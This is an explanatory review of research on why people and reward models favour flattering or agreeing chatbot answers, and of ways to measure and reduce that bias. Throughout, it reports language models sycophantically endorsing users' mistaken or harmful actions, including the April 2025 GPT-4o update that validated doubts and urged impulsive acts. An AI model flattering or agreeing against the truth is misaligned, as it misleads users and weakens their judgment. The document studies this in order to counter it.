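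In a later experiment by Johnson and Gardner, summarised in their 2005 paper *Effects of Team-Based Computer Interaction*, flattery worked only on people who had a lot of experience with computers. They tended to believe the flattering computer, felt better and judged its performance more favourably. Most computer users in an informal survey had expected experience to have the opposite effect.

This result doesn't fit well with the idea that social reactions fade with familiarity, but a significant effect in one group and not in another does not establish that the groups differ. The researchers also interpret their results very flexibly. In their 2005 experiment, 60 students worked alone, in a team of people, or in a team that included the computer. Johnson and Gardner found no overall effect, so they split the students by experience. Experienced students rated the computer's information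 lower when it was on their team (4.6, compared with 6.1 for those working alone). They explained this as a social reaction too, because groups sometimes turn against a member who reflects badly on them. If both kinder and harsher ratings count as treating the computer like a person, the theory is hard to refute.

### Liked but not believed

In Lee's *Flattery may get computers somewhere, sometimes* (2008), people played a trivia game with a computer that they knew might give wrong answers. The computer gave either purely factual feedback or feedback with added praise. Flattery improved people's impressions of the computer and its performance, but only among women and only when the computer used text with a cartoon character rather than a synthetic voice. The experiment had four factors and therefore 11 possible interactions, so these limits could be due to chance.

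Flattery also made participants more suspicious of the computer's feedback and less willing to follow its suggestions. In the second experiment of *What Triggers Social Responses to Flattering Computers* (Lee, 2010), people also found the flattering computer more socially attractive but doubted its claims more and were more likely to dismiss its answer. The doubts disappeared when people had to do a second task at the same time.

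This is a suitable test of the mindless account, and the result partly supports it. Distrusting a flatterer seems to take attention, which busy people have less of. Paid raters who work quickly might therefore like a flattering answer without questioning it, though that is a big extrapolation from a trivia game. Lee's first experiment complicates the explanation. Flattery made people who rely less on analytical thinking less likely to accept the computer's suggestions, while more analytical people showed no such tendency. If careful thought causes the distrust, we would expect the more analytical people to show it instead.

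In *The more humanlike, the better* (2010), a trivia computer spoke with either recorded human speech or a synthetic voice, and the effects of flattery were no larger with the human recording.

People may also think less about a computer's motives than about a person's. Between people, praise for an easy task can backfire by implying that the speaker expected little. In *Affective Feedback from Computers and its Effect on Perceived Ability and Affect*, Mishra (2006) repeated an experiment on such paradoxical effects with a computer as the evaluator. Participants responded to praise and blame but took both at face value.

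Praise also does not always improve people's opinion of a machine. In *Criticism or Praise* (Bracken, Jeffres and Neuendorf, 2004), people who received criticism as text reported more motivation and ability, remembered more, and considered the computer more intelligent. Raters may therefore choose differently depending on whether they are asked which answer is more pleasant or which is more intelligent.

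### Taking the user's side

The early experiments mostly concerned praise for people's work on a task. A chatbot can also tell people they were right in a quarrel, which gives them an ally as well as a compliment. Nass once designed something similar, which he and Yen describe in *The Man Who Lied to His Laptop*. It was a version of Clippy, Microsoft's animated office assistant, that asked users whether it had helped. If they said no, it said this made it really angry and proposed telling Microsoft.

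In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models take the user's side. They gave three kinds of text to 11 models, including GPT-4o and several Llama 3 models, and used another model to classify the replies. Among replies that clearly took a position, they calculated the share that endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

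People had endorsed the action in 39 per cent of 3,027 requests for advice, and the models' average was 48 per cent higher. The models also endorsed 51 per cent of the actions in 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and 47 per cent of those in 6,560 statements describing harmful, dishonest or otherwise problematic actions.

The paper's main figure, that models affirmed users 49 per cent more often than people did, seems to be a difference in percentage points, not a relative increase, because it matches the average of 48, 51 and 47. The human rate for the Reddit posts was zero because the researchers had selected posts with that verdict.

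Three preregistered experiments then tested the effects on 2,405 Americans. In study 2a, 804 people imagined being in one of four conflicts and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their behaviour, in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral one. In study 2b, 801 people read the neutral replies and were told that either a person or an AI had written them. In study 3, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of chat with a model that either took their side or did not.

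The table shows how much higher or lower people's answers were on 1-to-7 scales after affirming replies than after critical ones. Performance trust is belief in the adviser's ability, and moral trust is belief in its integrity.

| Outcome | Study 2a | Study 2b | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Performance trust | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Moral trust | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
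| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

All of these differences are statistically significant. The quality difference in study 3 is about a third of a standard deviation, judging by the width of its interval (0.27 to 0.66). The replies changed people's views of the conflict more than their ratings of the model. In letters to the other person, 75 per cent of participants who had read critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read affirming ones.

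Each participant judged only one kind of reply, so these ratings are more like a score or a thumbs up than a pairwise comparison. The affirming replies were less likely to consider the other person's point of view, and someone who sees an affirming and a critical reply side by side may notice that omission.

The experiments also had no neutral condition, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often read neutral replies as approval. The experiments compared approval only with disapproval, so the difference in ratings could come partly from people marking down a model that criticised them.

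### When flattery costs trust

In other studies, sycophancy made people trust a language model less. Participants in *Flattering to Deceive* (2024) could use or skip the model at each stage of a task. Those who received sycophantic answers relied on it less than the control group did, and only 29 of them used it and followed its answers throughout. The sycophancy group's reported trust also fell during the task, while the control group's rose.

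*Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun, 2025) varied compliments and agreement separately in an experiment with 224 people. The model was either complimentary or neutral, and it either changed its position to suit the user or kept its own. Changing position made the complimentary model seem less authentic and trustworthy, but made the neutral model seem more so.

The results probably conflict partly because the flattery was more obvious in some studies than in others. When a model compliments people and then switches to their view, they can easily recognize the flattery. If it agrees in a neutral tone, they may assume that their argument convinced it. The experiment by Cheng and colleagues offers some support for this explanation. Affirmation increased moral trust by 0.57 points less when the reply was warm and human-like than when it was neutral, though the difference was only just significant.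 Participants often described the affirming models as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

The subject may matter too. Lee's participants knew that the computer could get trivia questions wrong, but a quarrel has no correct answer to check a reply against, and most people already have an opinion about who was right. Repeated use also gives people more chances to catch a model agreeing with something false, whereas most participants in the experiments on conflicts read only one reply.

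Training data that favours sycophancy could therefore mainly favour the less obvious kind. If raters penalise gushing praise but reward quiet agreement, a developer could remove the compliments and still have a model that tells users they are right.

### Agreement in the preference data

The standard early evidence on preference data comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma and colleagues, 2023). According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in several commercial assistants, then looked for a cause in existing human judgments. People were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views. Shapira and colleagues report that this remained true after Sharma's team controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

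That is direct evidence about raters, which laboratory studies of users cannot provide, but it is a correlation in data collected for another purpose. Controlling for an answer's measured truthfulness cannot fully remove the effect of what raters believed, because the answer may have seemed more or less truthful to them than it was measured to be.

Even if agreeing answers win most comparisons, a reward model will not necessarily score them higher on average. Shapira and colleagues show that what matters is the average log-odds of agreement winning against correction:

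B = average of log( P(agreeing answer wins) / P(correcting answer wins) )

B is the average log-odds that agreement wins, taken only over pairs in which one response agrees with the user's mistake and the other corrects it. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters' choices exactly, the reward model gives agreement a higher average score only when B is above zero. Suppose that in nine out of ten such pairs, raters choose agreement 60 per cent of the time, a log-odds of 0.41. In the tenth, the mistake is so glaring that they choose agreement only 1 per cent of the time, a log-odds of −4.6. Raters then choose agreement in 54 per cent of all comparisons, but B is about −0.1, so the reward model gives correction a slightly higher average score.

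Such a bias favours whatever the user believes, so collecting opinions from both sides of a debate would not remove it. A reward model could learn to reward agreement with both supporters and opponents of a policy.

Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions to which they added a user's mistaken view. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer while admitting to being unsure. In others the user challenged the assistant's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 responses that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with the reward models. Agreeing responses had the higher average score on about 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. The rate was slightly higher when the user challenged the assistant, and similar across reward models.

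On most prompts, the reward models favoured correcting the user. Yet after fine-tuning with a reward model, the language model agreed with users' mistakes more often overall than before. Both results can be true because training changes behaviour most where the model was undecided.

Training can increase agreement overall even when the reward favours it on only a minority of prompts. As an invented example, suppose a model agrees with the user 50 per cent of the time on the 35 per cent of prompts where the reward favours agreement, and 5 per cent of the time on the rest. If training multiplies the odds of agreement by four on the first group and divides them by four on the second, agreement rises to 80 per cent on the first and falls to about 1 per cent on the second. Overall, it rises from 21 to 29 per cent.

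The reward models' scores are less direct evidence about human raters than the analysis by Sharma and colleagues. A reward model can score a wrong answer higher because it fails to detect the mistake, and it might score that answer just as highly if the user had expressed no opinion. The researchers also had a model write the agreeing and correcting responses, so the two sets may have differed in style as well as substance.

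Preference data may not be the only source of sycophancy. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that Perez and colleagues found more sycophancy in larger models. Larger models may be better at working out what a user believes.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

The best-known case of sycophancy in a released model is an update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI began rolling out on 24 April 2025 and completed the next day. Besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Late on 27 April, the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

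The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company wrote that the new reward based on thumbs ratings, which can favour agreeable responses, had probably amplified the problem. The model's memory of earlier conversations also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general.

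Adding a useful signal to the reward can increase flattery. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering response 0.5 lower than an honest one, while the thumbs reward scores it 0.8 higher. If the main reward has 90 per cent of the weight and the thumbs reward has the rest, the flattering response is 0.37 behind overall. If the main reward's weight drops to 60 per cent and the scores stay the same, the flattering response moves 0.02 ahead, and further training makes flattery more common.

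The same kind of approval then helped the update pass its final checks. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and several were worried about its tone and style. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and it gave more weight to the good results from its trial with users than to the testers' concerns. It later called that decision wrong and said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release.

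OpenAI's account is strong evidence that users can approve of a seriously sycophantic model, because the company is reporting its own test's failure. To measure how much the thumbs data contributed to the sycophancy, OpenAI would have to train the same update with and without it, much as Meta varied the weight on heart emojis.

### Pleasure, belief and missed errors

People may prefer a flattering or agreeable answer for different reasons, but the recorded preference is the same in each case. The approval may feel good, which is the social reaction that Fogg and Nass wanted to demonstrate. People may also already believe what the answer says and so judge it correct, as they would if they read it in an encyclopaedia. Or they may miss an error in the answer.

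The studies differ in how well they separate these causes.

| Study | What it can separate | What remains mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Fogg and Nass, flattery | Pleasure from useful information, because the praise did not depend on performance | Pleasure and belief, since flattered people also thought they had done better |
| Lee (2010) | Liking a flatterer from believing it, because the two moved in opposite directions | Why people became suspicious |
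| Sun | Compliments from agreement, because the experiment varied each independently | Whether agreement works through pleasure or belief |
| Cheng and colleagues, sycophancy | Agreement from a warm style | Pleasure and belief |
| Sharma and colleagues | Agreement from measured truthfulness | Pleasure and belief, and errors that the measure of truthfulness missed |
| Shapira and colleagues | Reward for agreement from reward for correction | All three causes, since they tested reward models and not people |

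The older experiments provide the strongest evidence that people enjoy flattery even when they don't believe it. In Lee's study, people were more attracted to a flattering computer but less willing to accept what it told them. This is hard to explain if people like flattery only because they think it is true. But those participants were judging a computer's personality and answering trivia questions, not choosing between two responses for a developer.

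With chatbots, much of the effect is probably due to people believing the affirmation. In study 2b, people who saw the adviser as more objective were influenced more by its affirmation, as we would expect if they treated it as evidence. However, Cheng and colleagues did not randomly assign how objective the adviser seemed, so some people may have called it objective because they already agreed with it.

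Labelling the adviser as human or AI does not settle the question either. The human label raised quality ratings by 0.64 points but did not significantly change how much affirmation influenced people's views of the conflict. This might be because people treated the reply purely as an argument, but CASA also predicts that they will react to a machine's approval as they do to a person's. With about 200 people in each group, the experiment could also easily have missed a modest difference in affirmation's influence between the labels.

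Having outsiders rate the answers would help only partly. An outsider is less likely to share the user's mistake and isn't the person being praised, so belief and pleasure at praise should both have less influence on the rating. Shapira and colleagues add that even a rater who doesn't share the mistake may choose an agreeing answer because it seems more supportive or helps the user save face. If outsiders did favour agreement less, researchers would still need to compare those who share the user's belief with those who don't.

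## How can social bias be told apart from other rater errors and reduced?

Raters also misjudge answers for reasons unrelated to treating a chatbot as a person. To separate these errors from social bias, researchers can ask whether a bias would still appear if raters thought a person had written the answer. If it would, raters may just be reacting to the text itself.

### Biases that need no social explanation

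Confident wording can make raters miss mistakes. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write some answers in a cautious tone and others in an authoritative one. Crowdworkers marked the errors, and the researchers checked 300 answers for each type of error themselves. The crowdworkers marked too few factual errors, especially in assertive answers. Other crowdworkers rated overall quality and tended to rate assertive answers higher (a correlation of 0.68), although better answers may also sound more confident.

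Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers were about as good. They called this evidence preliminary. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) cites a 2024 study with a similar finding, that reward models are biased against expressions of uncertainty. A confident human writer would probably mislead raters too, but Hosking and colleagues did not test this.

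Raters also favour long and neatly formatted answers. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a public arena run by the French government. When an answer exceeded its rival by one standard deviation on a feature, its estimated odds of winning were 8 per cent higher for length, 11 per cent higher for bold text and 17 per cent higher for varied vocabulary, after accounting for the other features and for which models wrote the answers. Even the 17 per cent increase would only raise the chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50 to about 54 per cent.

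A longer answer may also be more complete, so not all of the preference for longer answers is error. Readers have the same reasons to like a complete, well-organised answer from a person, but the arena votes cannot show whether they would, because every answer came from a model.

*Rejected Dialects* tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. When the researchers used software to convert a standard set of comparisons into the dialect, the models identified the better answer 4 percentage points less often on average. One model correctly favoured a refusal when a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, but favoured an answer that revealed it when the request was in the dialect.

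All 17 reward models also scored the converted texts lower than the originals. On texts written by people, mostly on social media, six models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American Language, and two showed no significant difference. Unnatural sentences from the conversion software may therefore explain part of the lower scores.

If human raters contributed to the penalty, it would be social in the ordinary sense, because prejudice against a dialect is prejudice against its speakers, but it would not be a reaction to the machine. Earlier research found a similar bias in how people and software label human-written tweets as offensive. Another possible cause is that the reward models saw too little of the dialect, which is rare in preference data.

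### Raters who contradict themselves

Sometimes a rating doesn't reflect any settled opinion. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found a PRISM participant who scored the same chatbot greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They also examined PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. One rater gave the maximum score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a reworded version.

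Such errors matter more when they are systematic, as they appear to be in PluriHarms. The less consistent half of its raters gave harm scores 13.2 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Removing the inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

However, "inconsistent" may unfairly describe some of these raters. Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much each person's scores varied across prompts on the same theme, compared with random sets of prompts that the person had rated. Prompts on the same theme can differ in how harmful they are, so a careful rater who notices the differences could look inconsistent. In simulations with five randomly chosen raters per prompt, using only consistent raters reversed 17 verdicts and using only inconsistent ones reversed 11. The choice of raters therefore matters, but these simulations don't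 show which raters were right.

Politeness to a chatbot cannot explain the PluriHarms result, because people were rating the prompts and not a chatbot's answers.

### Changing who asks for the rating

The test of politeness proposed earlier randomly varies whether the chatbot or a neutral page asks for the rating. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each of the two groups is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

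The 1.96 corresponds to the conventional 5 per cent significance threshold and the 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. An effect of d = 0.2 requires about 393 people per group, and d = 0.1 requires four times as many.

With thumbs up and down, the number of ratings needed depends on the percentages being compared. In the earlier example, a leniency of 0.5 raised the share of thumbs up from 60 to 71 per cent. Detecting that difference would take just under 300 ratings per version.

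In a live product, the chatbot's request could also change who responds. If the request led satisfied users to click thumbs up when they would normally ignore the buttons, the average rating would rise even though nobody was being polite. Researchers could avoid this by recruiting people who agree in advance to rate every answer.

Heyselaar made this comparison with desktop computers and found no difference, but nobody appears to have done it with a language model.

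### Changing who seems to have written the answer

Researchers can also show people the same answer with a randomly assigned "human" or "AI" label. To test whether the label changes how much credit people give for warmth, they would need a warm and a neutral version of each answer under both labels. With four groups, they would again need more than 3,000 people to detect a change of 0.2.

If the label made no difference, people might like warm writing whoever produced it, or they might be reacting mindlessly to the chatbot as if it were a person, as CASA predicts. To tell which, researchers could also present nearly the same sentences as a printed leaflet. A social reaction should be weaker when nobody seems to be talking to the reader, but a taste for warm prose should remain.

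Several experiments have varied the label, but not the warmth of the answers. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) used 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one small incident in many styles. GPT-4 wrote its own version of each passage, and then 556 people and 13 language models chose which version better matched the intended style.

| Labels shown | People who chose GPT-4's version | AI judges that chose GPT-4's version |
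|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped, so that GPT-4's version seemed human | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the human and AI labels changed people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and AI judges' choices by 34.3. The human label named Queneau, so some people may have deferred to a famous author. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with neutral labels, but only on AI judges, and found a similar bias. The effect would largely cancel out in ordinary preference data, where raters know both answers come from a machine.

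In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people to rate the logic of 32 comments on news articles, half of which contained a fallacy. The faulty comments averaged 3.35 out of 5 when labelled human-written, 2.53 when labelled AI-written, and 2.40 with no label. Sound comments scored about the same under every label.

People therefore seem to have been more lenient towards human writers than towards a machine, the opposite of what politeness to chatbots would predict. Those who believed a human had written the comments, with or without AI help, may also have read less carefully, since they finished about three minutes sooner. The effect is much larger than in most other label experiments, such as those by Festor and colleagues, and needs to be replicated.

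The experiments by Rubin and colleagues come closest to showing whether a label changes how much raters reward a social cue, because labelling replies as human mainly improved ratings of those that emphasised sharing or caring.

Studies that let people guess the author are harder to interpret. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) found that raters tended to prefer human writing when they could recognise it, and machine writing when they could not. But raters who are good at spotting human writing may also have different tastes. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 people compared AI answers with real answers from an online platform. The AI answers seemed less human in 93.3 per cent of comparisons but still won 60.4 per cent of the preference judgments. An answer therefore doesn't have to seem human to be preferred, though asking about humanness and preference on the same screen may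 have influenced the results.

### Changing who judges

If the person in a conversation and an outsider judged the same responses, comparing their ratings would show how much taking part matters. Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison using whole conversations in *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*. Crowdworkers talked to GPT-4o or a Llama model for about ten turns each and rated how much they liked the conversation. Three outsiders then rated 96 of the 314 conversations, imagining themselves as the user.

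The two sets of ratings had a correlation of only 0.14 for conversations about emotional experiences and 0.35 for informational ones. With about 50 conversations of each kind, these figures are imprecise. The outsiders also disagreed with one another so often that the correlation could hardly have exceeded 0.7 even if users and outsiders had the same underlying preferences, but both observed correlations are well below that.

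A low correlation does not show that users were more lenient or more easily charmed, because they may have known better whether the chatbot had understood them. Average ratings would help test for leniency, but the published averages are hard to compare because they cover all the conversations for users and only a selection for outsiders. Numaya and colleagues also did not ask anyone to choose between two replies, which is how raters produce most preference data.

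### Comparisons and outside raters

Asking raters to compare two answers removes the effect of their leniency when it applies equally to both. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026) shows why this can be useful. In the study, 124 crowdworkers rated 200 conversations about films on 18 qualities. For 17 of the 18, the estimated reliability of a single rating was zero until the researchers adjusted for how strict each rater was. After the adjustment, raters agreed to some extent on which conversations were better.

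These conversations were between people, so raters can differ greatly in strictness even when no machine is involved. Comparisons would remove both these differences and the effect of politeness, but not a preference for style. In the French votes, which were all comparisons, longer answers with more bold text still won more often.

Outside raters should be harder to flatter, but they are unreliable judges of the social side of a conversation. With about five raters per conversation, Müller and colleagues estimated a reliability of 0.69 for accuracy and satisfaction, but only 0.47 for rapport and 0.41 for how human the recommender seemed. Many of the other ratings largely reflected one overall impression. A developer who uses only outside raters may reduce the effect of flattery but miss whether an answer comforted the person who needed it. Outside raters also have biases of their own. The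 crowdworkers who missed errors in confident answers were not part of the conversations either.

### Correcting for style

Arenas can also adjust their rankings statistically. Style control adds a term for the difference in style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A wins) = sigmoid(strength of model A − strength of model B + γ × (style of A − style of B))

The weight γ measures how strongly a feature such as length is associated with winning, and the strengths measure how the models compare after adjusting for style. γ includes both the undeserved credit b and any real quality that accompanies the style, such as the completeness of a longer answer, so the correction is not ideal.

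In the French arena, adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places, and one model that used heavy formatting fell 48 places. But Zilinskas and colleagues compared the results with external benchmarks and found no evidence that the adjusted rankings measured ability better. They recommend publishing both rankings side by side.

The effect of style control also depends on who rated the answers. In *WorldPM* (2025), style control hardly changed how well preference models predicted expert judgments, but it substantially changed how well they predicted crowd votes and judgments by GPT-4. The strict quality control behind the expert data may be one reason. If so, careful rating might prevent some of the bias that developers would otherwise have to correct.

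Researchers could test more directly for an effect of warmth by rewriting an answer to be warmer, keeping its content the same, and having people compare the two versions. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) used rewriting to test a reward model trained on HH-RLHF. The reward model disagreed with the human choice on 26 per cent of the original pairs, and rewriting texts in a more positive tone made disagreement more likely. The reward model is therefore sensitive to tone, but people judged only the original texts and might also have chosen differently if they had seen the rewritten ones.

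### Filtering and instructing raters

Repeating a few items is a cheap way to find raters who contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5 per cent of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They do not know whether removing inconsistent raters produces better reward models. They found that characteristics such as age, education and political views hardly predicted inconsistency, so developers cannot easily screen raters in advance.

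Filtering raters for consistency would do little to reduce social bias, because someone who always prefers the more flattering answer would pass every consistency check. To find such raters, a developer would need test pairs in which the more flattering answer is clearly worse.

A written rubric that tells raters to judge qualities such as accuracy and relevance separately might stop warmth from influencing every judgment. But Hosking and colleagues found that separating these qualities is difficult even with clear definitions. They showed crowdworkers answers that a model had written for a different request. These answers were irrelevant but should not have contained more factual errors than usual, yet the crowdworkers also marked them as less factual. Inattention probably doesn't explain this, because raters gave the mismatched answer the lower rating in over 97 per cent of cases.

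Developers could also require raters to explain their choices. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) did this in a study of literary writing, partly to identify people who were choosing at random, and excluded people who used AI to write their explanations. It also cites evidence that explanations make labels more reliable. Explanations might reveal a rater who openly rewards friendliness, but they would miss influences that people don't notice or admit, such as the politeness that participants denied in the original experiments.

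### AI judges

Studies of labels disagree about whether AI judges inherit human biases. In Haverals and Martin's experiment, AI judges had a stronger preference than people did for writing labelled as human, while Nahar and colleagues found that GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave similar ratings whatever the label.

The tasks may explain the difference. Haverals and Martin's judges saw both labels side by side and assessed literary style, which has no clear standard. Nahar and colleagues had each model rate the logic of one comment at a time. An experiment could separate the effect of the format from that of the quality being judged by having the same models judge both kinds of text, one at a time and in pairs. Developers can already avoid the problem by not telling the judge who wrote each text.

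Hiding who wrote a text would not stop a judge from favouring a familiar style. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) compared feedback from teaching assistants with feedback from a language model. Even with a written rubric, an AI judge rated the model's feedback higher than human raters did and rated the teaching assistants' feedback lower than they did.

AI judges can also disagree with the people a chatbot is meant to help. In automated evaluations, the chatbot in *AI Companions for Young Adult Caregivers* (2026) did better than the model it was based on. People who used the two for their own problems rated it no higher overall, and more often found its replies too practical. The main judge, GLM 5.2, had written the chatbot's training data, so it may have favoured its own style. A judge from another company split evenly between the two chatbots, but the order of the answers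 strongly affected its choices. The automated evaluations covered only single replies, while users judged whole conversations.

Checking a reward model with an AI judge may give false reassurance if both make the same mistakes. Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label the HH-RLHF pairs. It agreed with the human choice on 86 per cent of the pairs that the reward model got right both before and after training on that dataset, but on only 34 per cent of those the reward model got wrong both times. The two models may share a bias, or the human choices on those pairs may have been careless. To find out which, researchers would need a new group of people to judge the disputed pairs without seeing the earlier labels.

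### Is it an error to enjoy warmth?

Whether developers should correct for raters' enjoyment of warm answers depends on what the rating is for. Warmth is a legitimate reason to choose an answer when raters are asked which one they enjoyed more, but it should not affect their choice when they are asked which is more accurate. The question "Which answer is better?" leaves raters to decide how much enjoyment should count.

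However, people's initial preferences may change with more thought or experience. In the month-long experiment by Kirk and colleagues, the sociable models lost much of their appeal. Someone choosing a model for long-term use might reasonably give more weight to later ratings.

People may also dislike an answer because it challenges them. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), users discussed their opinions with different versions of an AI. Their average satisfaction was 3.76 out of 5 with a version designed to be objective and 4.41 with the standard version, and they trusted the objective version less. Their confidence in their opinions fell in 13.9 per cent of discussions with the objective version, compared with 3.6 per cent with the standard one. If doubt led to the lower ratings, training on those ratings would discourage a model from giving people reasons to reconsider. But users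 may also have disliked the objective version's manner, since they rated it much lower on respect, and doubt is only an improvement when the original opinion was poorly founded.

Developers could ask the same people to choose again after a few days, or after they have found out whether the advice worked. If people still preferred the warm answer and it was as accurate as the other one, there would be little reason to call their preference an error. If they changed their minds after learning that it was wrong, the first rating would be a poor training signal. A lasting preference could come from attachment, so developers should also ask in the second round how useful the answer turned out to be.
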